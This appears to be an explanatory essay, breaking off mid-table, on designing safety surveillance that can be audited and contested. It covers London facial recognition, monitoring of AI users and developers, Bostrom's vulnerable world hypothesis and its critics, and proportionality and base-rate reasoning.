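# Surveillance for safety and civil liberties: how to design monitoring that can be audited and contested

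## What is monitored for safety, and which liberties are at stake?

Safety monitoring means watching people, organisations, machines or goods to notice a serious danger in time to stop it. Police forces and intelligence services have long done this. AI companies now do it too, because a chatbot that can help with essays may also help with cyberattacks, and some researchers and officials want outsiders to monitor the AI companies themselves. The dangers range from a single shooting to an engineered pandemic, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that very extensive surveillance might be the only protection against the worst of them. The liberties at stake are privacy, free expression and inquiry, association, due process (a fair procedure before and after the authorities act against someone) and equal treatment.

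Preventive control is monitoring and intervention meant to stop a harmful act before it happens. Punishment waits for the act and then requires proof of who committed it. Deterrence also comes before the act, but it works through the mind of the person who might commit it. Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, mentions an empty police car with a uniformed mannequin inside, which slows traffic for a while although nobody is watching the road. For preventive control the mannequin would be useless. Somebody has to have real information and be ready to act on it, and the people concerned may have no idea that anyone is looking. Andrejevic also recounts the standard success story of predictive policing: an officer in Santa Cruz, California, ate his lunch in a car park because a computer forecast had put it on his list for that shift, and arrested two women when they tried to break into cars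 there. (He calls this pre-emption, and keeps "prevention" for work on the causes of crime. Preventive control, as a term, leaves that work out.)

### Users, developers, materials, populations

A company that runs an AI model can search its users' conversations for signs of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this case in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They also give a second purpose for user monitoring, which is to find vulnerable people whom the system may be harming psychologically.

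Monitoring can also target AI developers and their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems). Developers use their most capable models inside the company first, and Bengio and colleagues note that no outsider oversees that use. One proposal is to build chips that can certify who is running what, where and how much, so that a regulator could check a developer's claims without seeing the model. Making such chips efficient and fitting them into data centres is still future work.

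Monitoring can also cover dangerous materials and tools. The usual example is commercial DNA synthesis, in which a laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule by post. Screening means checking the order, before it ships, for sequences that could help build a dangerous pathogen.

Finally, some systems monitor whole populations, or at least everyone who walks down a particular street. In London, police cameras turn each passing face into biometric data and compare it with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, drawn mostly from custody photographs. According to Metropolitan Police figures in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the 12 months to September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, in which the system flagged someone who was not the person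 on the list.

### Mass and targeted monitoring

In *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) classes surveillance as targeted if it starts with suspicion of a particular individual or organisation, and untargeted if it starts without a suspect. The relevant definitions for safety monitoring are slightly wider. Mass monitoring means collecting or scanning data about everyone in a group without prior suspicion of any member. Targeted monitoring means watching a particular person, firm or site on stated grounds of suspicion or risk. Because risk is included, inspecting a laboratory that stores lethal viruses, for example, counts as targeted monitoring even if nobody suspects the staff of anything.

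In practice, targeted and untargeted surveillance overlap. The London police know whom they are looking for, but they scan everybody to find those people. Intelligence services may not even start with a name. FRA points out that a service can identify a target after it has collected and filtered the data, which makes it hard to say when the intrusion on a given person began.

The definition also doesn't depend on who collects the data. In 2016 David Anderson, then the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote about "bulk powers", which give the authorities access to large stores of communications data and which he distinguished from "mass surveillance". FRA quotes his view that a power counts as bulk whether the government or a private company holds the data. An AI company that runs an automated filter over every conversation is therefore doing mass monitoring. If it then opens one user's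 history because of what the filter found, that part is targeted.

### Five stages, from collection to redress

All of these systems go through the same five stages: collection, detection, review, action and redress. The first four follow the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British intelligence intercepting internet traffic in bulk. The judges distinguished between the interception, the automated search with selectors such as an email address, the first reading by an analyst, and the use of the result, which might include sending it to a foreign service. Redress is whatever the affected person can do afterwards.

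The British government argued in that case that interception meaningfully intruded on privacy only when somebody selected a message for examination. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that the right to private life applies at every stage, weakly when a service intercepts messages and discards them at once, and more strongly as the process goes on. The same disagreement arises wherever a machine does the initial screening. The Metropolitan Police's lead for facial recognition told Reuters that the scan was "very, very fleeting" and that the data was destroyed straight afterwards, while campaigners objected that the police were screening people whom nobody suspected.

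Collection also affects expression and association, since people may say less, search for less or stay at home if they believe someone is keeping a record. *UK's Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that the European Court of Human Rights found the British bulk interception regime in breach of Article 10 of the European Convention, on free expression, as well as Article 8, on private life. In May 2026 the London police used facial recognition at a protest for the first time. They told Reuters they had intelligence of a possible threat from someone attending, and had placed the cameras on the approaches to the march, not along its route. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that an identity check could not become a condition of free speech.

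At the detection stage a watchlist, a keyword or a statistical model picks out a few cases from the many. Association comes up again here, in a different way, because the model may count a person's contacts against them. Chicago's police had a "heat list" of roughly 400 people supposedly most likely to be involved in violent crime. According to Andrejevic, the program behind it drew on arrests and convictions and also on information about the people with whom those on record were in contact. Robert McDaniel, who was 22, learned of the program when an officer came to his door to warn him that the police were watching. (The warning is deterrence, so the Chicago scheme was a mixture.)

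Equal treatment also depends mostly on detection, but partly on where the cameras are placed. In Croydon, a south London district that the police chose partly for its high crime rate, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 people in six months, and residents presumably passed them far more often than other Londoners. The software may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The police say that tests by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias, but Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that others dispute that analysis.

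During review, a person examines the flagged case and decides whether it warrants concern. This intrudes on privacy more than the earlier stages because a person is now reading the material. Due process also begins here, but the protection it offers depends on how independent the reviewer is from the machine. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that facial-recognition alerts change what officers find suspicious, and so weaken the human check.

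The action that follows can be small. During the operation that Reuters watched, officers stopped a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, and there was no warrant for his arrest. In other settings, the action could be closing an account, refusing a DNA order or passing a user's conversations to the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports a case of the last kind, described in a Florida arrest report, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. The due process question at this stage is whether the evidence was good enough for what the authorities did with it.

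Redress depends on people knowing what was done to them. They know at once when the police stop them in the street, but may never learn that an intelligence service has read their emails. In a 2023 update, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that people in every EU member state can in principle complain to a judge, but that strict rules on evidence and on who has standing to sue may keep them out of court.

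### Auditability, contestability and function creep

Auditability means that an independent party can establish what a monitoring system did and whether it followed its rules. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for records that "authorised parties" can reconstruct and verify. Under that definition, the operator might be the only authorised party, and outsiders would still be unable to check the system.

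Contestability means that an affected person can learn of a decision, challenge it before someone able to reverse it, and obtain a remedy. In their standards for the oversight of intelligence services, Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk (2016) call for oversight before a measure begins and for overseers who can declare a measure unlawful and provide redress. An overseer who can only read files and write reports supports auditing but cannot give the affected person a remedy.

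A system can be auditable without giving people a way to contest its decisions. *Soei* (2026) describes a prototype ledger for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, with little supervision). It turned five months of one developer's agent activity into a tamper-evident record of 42,398 events. Checking the whole record takes a third of a second, and an inspector could replay the events in order. If an AI company kept such a ledger of every account it closed, an auditor could confirm each step, but the people who had lost their accounts might still have no explanation and nobody to appeal to.

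Shaun Thompson's case is nearly the reverse. The London system misidentified him in 2024 and officers detained him, so he knew what had happened. He and Big Brother Watch took the police to the High Court. He lost in April 2026, but the court heard his case and could have ruled in his favour. Auditing the system would be harder. It deletes the faces that do not match to protect the privacy of passers-by, but this also prevents anyone from establishing later how many wanted people walked past undetected. The count of 10 false alerts comes from the police themselves. Laboratory tests of the software help, but they do not show what happened in the street.

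Both properties matter more if the system changes over time. Function creep is the spread of a monitoring system to purposes, people or data beyond those it was approved for. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. He argues that each step looks like a little more of the same, while the system is turning into something else. Britain may provide an example. London's watchlist consists mainly of people the police have had in custody, and the government has pledged to consider letting the police use images from the passport and driving-licence databases, according to Biometric Update. People provided those photographs so they could travel and drive. Whether the change would count as function creep probably depends on how it came about, since an extension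 that a parliament has openly debated and voted for is hardly imperceptible.

### When watching a machine means watching a person

Monitoring an AI developer raises questions about trade secrets and other intellectual property, and about what rivals or foreign governments might learn. Bengio and colleagues value chip-based checks because countries could use them to verify an agreement without exposing sensitive designs. Unlike monitoring people, inspecting a firm's chips need not intrude on anyone's private life, opinions or friendships. Due process still matters to the firm, because an inspector can be wrong or favour some firms over others.

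This is true only while the firm or machine holds no information about people. A DNA order shows what a scientist is working on. A campaign group can be a target like any other organisation, and its membership list shows who associates with whom. With AI agents, monitoring the machine and monitoring the person overlap almost completely. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an agent's activity log records all its inputs and outputs and may include personal information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents actively collect and use such data as well as reproducing it, and gives the example of a person who uses separate agents for their calendar, financial planning and web browsing. An investigator checking whether those agents behaved properly will also read about the person's appointments, money and interests.

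In a single developer's files, *Soei* found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw agent logs of 16 of 45 sessions, 1,326 records in all. Only 44 of those records were in text a human had typed. The other 1,282 were in the agents' own messages and the commands they passed to their tools, because the agents kept repeating secrets they had come across. A user who was careful about what to type would not have prevented much of this. Deleting a conversation may not help either, since *PromptPET* (2026) warns that providers may keep deleted user data in human-review or safety systems.

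*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that developers log selectively and control who can read the logs. The *Soei* prototype filters data before storing it, and its ledger contained no credential-like strings. But a filter would have much more trouble finding a user's description of an illness, or of a plan for a demonstration, because such text lacks the recognisable pattern of a password.

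## Why might preventing catastrophe require watching people?

Police can look for a thief after a car break-in, but some dangers might leave nobody alive to investigate. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology ever made destruction on that scale easy, governments might have to watch everyone all the time to prevent it.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that governments have been especially careful.

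### "Easy nukes"

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret further. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close the physics departments, the dismissed students and professors would have sat around guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. The government could have tried to confiscate the materials, but metal is everywhere, and broken glass would have stayed scattered across the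 landscape. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, and that the survivors would have lived with paid informers, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. (He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order breaks down completely.)

Figures in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), make the story less far-fetched. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs around $50,000. One modern American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The energy is cheap, so these weapons have stayed out of most people's hands largely because fissile material is hard to get, which is a fact of physics that nobody arranged.

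### The hypothesis and its conditions

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
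- The world has limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

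Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Even if very few people would ever carry out an attack, the chance that someone will do so rises with the number who are able to. If N people have the ability and each has a small, independent probability p of attacking in a given year, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, that is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have the ability and about 63 per cent if a million do. These numbers are only illustrative, but Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may belong to the part of the residual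 that no threat of punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He calls this proportion plausible but does not derive it from data.

The harm each attack can do also matters. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if that team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years unless states changed how they police and govern.

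### Dangers that come from states, crowds and accidents

Bostrom's case for surveillance is mainly about the risk that individuals could easily cause mass destruction, which is only one way the world could be vulnerable.

Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike", in which a new technology gives powerful states a strong incentive to attack. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, either superpower might have hoped to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used in retaliation. Watching citizens would do little to reduce this incentive. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make the problem worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations.

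In the "worse global warming" scenario, many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. A government can usually deal with polluters after the fact, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. The hard part is getting enough governments to agree on the rules.

The last possibility is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatonnes. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes would not contribute. A similar error in a more dangerous experiment could in principle end civilisation without anyone intending harm. Watching the physicists would not reveal the error, because they would be doing their normal work.

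### Why milder measures fall short, in Bostrom's view

Bostrom argues that each of the less intrusive options helps in some cases, but none works in general. Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover what one scientist has hidden. It also gets harder as more people know, since only one of them has to think publishing is a good idea. Restricting materials works very well when they are rare, but does nothing when they are already in every kitchen. Deterrence works on people who care what happens to them, but the apocalyptic residual by definition includes people who don't.

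Changing people's motives sounds more promising, but Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reasoning is that nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. It might take one, or hundreds, or many thousands. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Out of a range of three to six orders, that is between 10 and 5 per cent of the possibilities. (The range here is a reconstruction. Bostrom says only "several".)

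He rejects a general halt to technology, because it would require inventors everywhere to stop and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But if the protective technology is much harder to develop than the destructive one, or if attackers keep the advantage permanently, this only delays the danger.

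That leaves preventive policing that can stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like. (The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate.) Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

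If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. Only the few who carry on after repeated warnings are arrested. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encryption would not hide much, because the cameras could see what people typed and what was on their screens.

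Bostrom includes some safeguards. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human overseers monitor the freedom officers. In a footnote, he suggests that the system could instead send an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least 10 thought it warranted investigation. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could use the system.

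Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. This often-quoted figure is a condition of his calculation, not an estimate of what the system would cost now. For eight billion people, it would come to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might still save money overall, because it would also reduce ordinary crime and the cost of courts and prisons.

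Bostrom doesn't think it would be safe to wait until a catastrophic technology appears before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A system that takes years to build would come too late. Governments might therefore build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He suggests that the risk might be smaller if several independent parties had to consent before the system could operate, and if each official saw only the information needed for a decision.

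Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other reasons might outweigh it. Some of his critics have read his argument as a proposal. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that he says little about the difficulties of stronger policing and global governance and almost nothing about the downsides, though he does spend a paragraph on despotism, conformity and the loss of refuge for people with unpopular beliefs.

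Still, he writes that if one person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. That is a strong conclusion, even though it applies only under that condition, so each of its premises deserves scrutiny.

### How many people would do it?

People could have many motives for destroying the world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists fanatics who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecoterrorists who see human extinction as necessary for the biosphere, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. It also mentions negative utilitarians, whose moral theory gives priority to reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this theory seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly.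 These examples don't show how many such people there are or whether they could organise anything.

Their goals also differ. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes between killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, hundreds of attackers could each destroy one city for revenge or ransom, and civilisation could fall although none of them wanted it to. A single attacker could kill billions with a pathogen, but would have to want that result or be willing to accept it. Evidence that many people are violent is therefore much more relevant to the nuclear scenario than to the biological one.

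In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Catherine Brewer (2022) argues that Bostrom's category is too broad. Terrorists who threaten destruction to get something might settle for part of it, so governments could negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake won't negotiate, but there are fewer of them, and they are probably less well connected and less competent. Of these, only those with the knowledge and the means matter. Brewer adds that terrible attacks already seem fairly easy to carry out, yet they keep not happening. Either they are harder than they look, the people who want them are less capable than one might think, or existing precautions work better than expected.

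The track record comes from a period when mass destruction was hard, and Brewer accepts that this is a fair objection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Two such groups in several decades is reassuring if building the next weapon takes a large organisation, but much less so if one graduate student could do it.

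The size of the residual might also depend on how people are governed. Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for *Global Policy*, warns against treating the residual as a fixed group of villains. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the people who would want to end civilisation. If he is right, surveillance and policing meant to stop such people could create more of them.

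A character in a novel is weak evidence for this, though Ćirković also cites scholarship on totalitarian ideology. If the effect is real, its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If the number of would-be attackers doubles, a system that stops 99 per cent of them still leaves far fewer successful attacks than there would be without surveillance, while one that stops 40 per cent leaves more.

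### Must dangerous technology spread?

Ćirković also objects that the urn makes invention look like a lottery. He argues that each technology builds on earlier steps, so researchers could map the possible technologies, identify the black balls and avoid them. He compares the problem to a car that won't start. The owner may despair at the thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows what the parts do and which tend to fail.

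But mechanics learn this from cars that other people have already built and broken, and nobody has a stock of ruined civilisations to study. A good map might also be dangerous to have. Nielsen recounts how the nuclear weapon designer Ted Taylor described a crude bomb to a journalist only in general terms, and a physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. Nielsen also thinks early warnings about AI inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. Bostrom says in a footnote that risk assessment can increase risk by producing hazardous information.

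Steering development requires regulators to recognise dangerous research early enough and to regulate it without stopping something useful. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that he would discourage because it might make bombs easier to produce. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, counters that a ban would mainly bind firms such as GE and Hitachi, which want the technology for nuclear power, and would have much less effect on North Korea or Iran. Regulation could then leave a larger share of the technology's use to the most dangerous users.

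These objections make it less certain that every dangerous invention will reach everybody, but they don't show that any particular one can be contained. Bostrom himself thinks a new technique might at first need special equipment and skills, and for some years only the staff of certain laboratories could use it. The kind of monitoring that would be enough depends heavily on how long that period lasts.

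### Can defences keep pace?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* offers a more optimistic version of the urn, in which every black ball has an antidote among the white ones. Bioterrorism, for example, could be countered by better vaccines, protective equipment or even genetically improved immune systems. In that case, faster progress would make the world safer by shortening the time between a danger and its antidote, and having many inventors would make the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time.

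If the urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the antidote. If they draw two at a time, the black ball and the antidote have a one in nine chance of being drawn together, so the chance that the black ball comes first falls to about 44 per cent. If they draw five at a time, it falls to about 28 per cent.

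But the example assumes that an antidote exists and that it works as soon as somebody discovers it. Bostrom doubts that every danger has an antidote, and mentions nuclear weapons as a case where no protective technology may be possible. Even if scientists invent a vaccine in the same month as a pathogen, people still have to manufacture and administer it, while the pathogen spreads by itself. Blast-resistant buildings, an idea from the essay, would be even harder to deploy in time.

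Another obstacle, Nielsen points out, is that markets provide too little safety, because it is often close to a public good and benefits everyone whether or not they pay. He discusses a tax on technologies that impose risks on others, perhaps including an AI danger tax, and new financial instruments of the kind that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has been developing. Nielsen regards the general problem of getting a liberal society and its markets to favour protective technology as unsolved.

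### Would the surveillance work?

Bostrom argues that whether surveillance could prevent an attack depends on the kind of attack. A system could intercept preparations only if they took long enough, were visible and looked different from permitted activities. Building a bomb out of household materials might look like repairing a window. Missing plotters and accusing innocent people would both matter, but he writes that after a few cities had been destroyed, a frightened public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

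*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), a short article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against the aim of perfect security and points out that mass surveillance did not prevent terrorist attacks "from Boston to Paris". This is a good argument against anyone who promises perfection, but it is weaker evidence on whether surveillance stops some attacks, because a list of attacks that happened leaves out the ones that were prevented. Bostrom's system would also be far more intrusive than anything the authorities in Boston or Paris had. But his worst case does require near-perfection, because if one release of a pathogen can kill billions, a system that catches nine attackers out of ten only postpones the disaster.

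Brewer grants Bostrom the best case, in which well-meaning people run an effective global system that everyone has agreed to democratically. She thinks it would still limit free thought, discourage eccentricity, and become a single point of failure if governments relaxed their other precautions. She then drops the assumptions one by one. Attackers could move out of reach if the system weren't global, and less well-meaning operators could use it for their own ends. Somebody who wants to do great harm might even apply for a job there.

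*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a world government with these powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused many of the deadliest events in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's population. A global state would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to protect its position, and might suppress inventions that threatened its control. The essay partly misdescribes Bostrom's argument, since it treats the Panopticon as a way to stop dangerous inventions from appearing, whereas Bostrom thinks good policing and governance would make it safe to continue research. But the objection about incentives still holds, because rulers who can see everything could use the cameras for purposes other than the original one, and such a regime might be impossible to remove.

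Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, also in *Global Policy*, regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical use of security thinking may lead. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might allow harm later. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but those against risks have no obvious end because something could always go wrong. They also worry that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of humanity.

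Ćirković thinks these critics have misunderstood Bostrom, who proposes measures that grow only in proportion to the danger. He is right about what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom also argues only for suppressing acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, which excludes most political and religious disputes. However, the tag around a dissident's neck would record a meeting as clearly as it would record a bomb. Bostrom's limit restricts what officials may do with that information, so it protects the dissident only if officials respect it.

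Nielsen finds the Panopticon repellent, but he thinks people should investigate whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that a system protects existing liberties while it detects catastrophic threats. He offers no design, but he is encouraged by how badly designed most past systems were. Their operators usually had little outside oversight and put the regime's interests first, so there may be many easy improvements that nobody has tried.

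### Watching a few places instead of everyone

In practice, Bostrom recommends starting with much more limited measures. Governments could require background checks and closer monitoring in certain laboratories, track key biological materials and equipment, and make suppliers check who their customers are. Anyone who wanted synthetic DNA would order it from one of a few closely monitored providers instead of buying a machine to make it. These are choke points that an attacker has to pass through but most people never encounter. Controlling them limits how many people are able to carry out an attack.

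Choke points still involve watching people. A DNA company that screens every order monitors all its customers, most of whom are ordinary scientists, but it sees only their orders, not their home or social lives. The United States already vets people who work with certain dangerous pathogens, and such access controls have become more important since the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in the existing rules. Nobody coordinates them globally, so an attacker can look for a country with looser ones. They also focus on physical samples, although biological information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

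Some of the opponents come closest to agreeing on this point. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects a global panopticon, but accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk with little downside, as agreements and monitoring have done with nuclear weapons. Bostrom would accept these measures but add that they cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

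For engineered pandemics, choke points and defences complement each other fairly well. Screening makes an attack harder to prepare, and monitoring for outbreaks gives doctors a chance to respond if somebody evades the screening. AEI prefers such early warning to what it calls omniscient surveillance, and wants spare capacity in critical infrastructure so that a society can withstand a shock and adapt. This seems right for dangers that most people would survive and could learn from, but it is a poor defence against a pathogen that kills billions before anyone has adapted. AEI itself expects the destructive power of individuals to grow faster than the defensive power of states.

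Bostrom notes that hackers have already held cities' services to ransom, but he thinks far more people would do that than would use a nuclear weapon, because the damage is so much smaller. The number of cybercriminals is therefore a bad guide to the size of the apocalyptic residual. Where the damage from a cyberattack can be repaired, better software and backups can provide much of the protection.

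AI has given this field a new choke point, the company that runs the model. The automated cyberattacks that Anthropic blocked in 2025 show that people do try to misuse these systems and that the operator can sometimes notice. They don't show how many attempts the company missed, and they aren't evidence that AI has put the devastation of civilisation within an individual's reach. This control would fail for a model that people can download and run on their own machines. Screening DNA orders would keep some of its value, because a would-be bioterrorist who got instructions from such a model might still need to order DNA, but there may be no similar later step at which to stop a hacker.

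If easy nukes existed in their pure form, with the materials in every home and no defence, only something like universal monitoring would address the threat. No one knows whether any such recipe exists, and Nielsen doubts that the hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever invent. He suggests comparing it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" and treating the two as ends of a scale. Under the friendly hypothesis, such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic.

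Much of the practical disagreement is about warning time. If a technique at first works only in a few well-equipped laboratories, governments would have some years to watch those laboratories, work on a defence and debate whether anything more intrusive is necessary. Bostrom's case for building the larger system in advance is strongest if the technique is easy to use as soon as it is published.

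## When is mass monitoring proportionate to the threat?

Bostrom's case for building surveillance in advance concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet, but courts and legislators have to judge systems that already exist. In Europe and many other places, they use a four-step proportionality test. First, the monitoring must serve a legitimate aim. Second, it must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to that aim. Third, it must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well. Fourth, the harm from the intrusion must not outweigh the benefits of the monitoring, a step that lawyers often call balance. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the intrusion to have a basis in law and to leave the essence of the affected right intact.

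The order of the steps is useful because if a system doesn't work, nobody has to decide how much privacy a prevented attack is worth. In public debate, people tend to go straight to weighing privacy against safety, which assumes that the system works and that no less intrusive measure would.

### Legitimate aim

Few monitoring systems fail the first step, because hardly anyone disputes that governments may try to stop terrorism or child abuse. The aim still has to be specific, because the later steps depend on it and almost any surveillance contributes a little to an aim as broad as "safety".

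The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. According to an official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014), the purpose was to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects. The programme's success therefore depends on the suspects and plots it uncovered, not on the number of records or searches.

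The EU's rules on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse have three aims: to find copies of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse, to find new abuse images, and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Each task needs different software with a different error rate, so scanning could be proportionate for one but not another.

### Suitability and the base rate

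A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. This happens when the thing it looks for is rare. Bayes' rule gives the precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that are real threats:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of the group that poses the threat), s is the share of real threats that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless people that it flags.

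Suppose that an AI company has 1 billion users and that 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning violence. (All these numbers are invented.) A classifier, which is software that sorts cases into categories, flags 99 per cent of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It produces 990 true flags and about 1 million false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 0.1 per cent.

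Suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation, and keep 95 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 940 true flags and 10,000 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 8.6 per cent. This is a large improvement, but more than nine out of ten of the people still flagged are innocent. At five minutes per case, the review would take about 50 people a year.

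For half of its flags to be right without human review, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 990 of a billion users. That is a false-positive rate of about one in a million, roughly a thousand times lower than before. As a rule of thumb, a detector that catches nearly all real threats reaches 50 per cent precision when its false-positive rate roughly equals the base rate. With the same human review afterwards, a false-positive rate of about one in 10,600 would be enough.

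The other way to raise precision is to monitor a group in which the threat is more common. If the company had grounds to monitor only 100,000 people, of whom one in a thousand was planning violence, the original classifier would correctly flag 99 people and wrongly flag about 100.

| Invented scenario | True flags | False flags | Precision |
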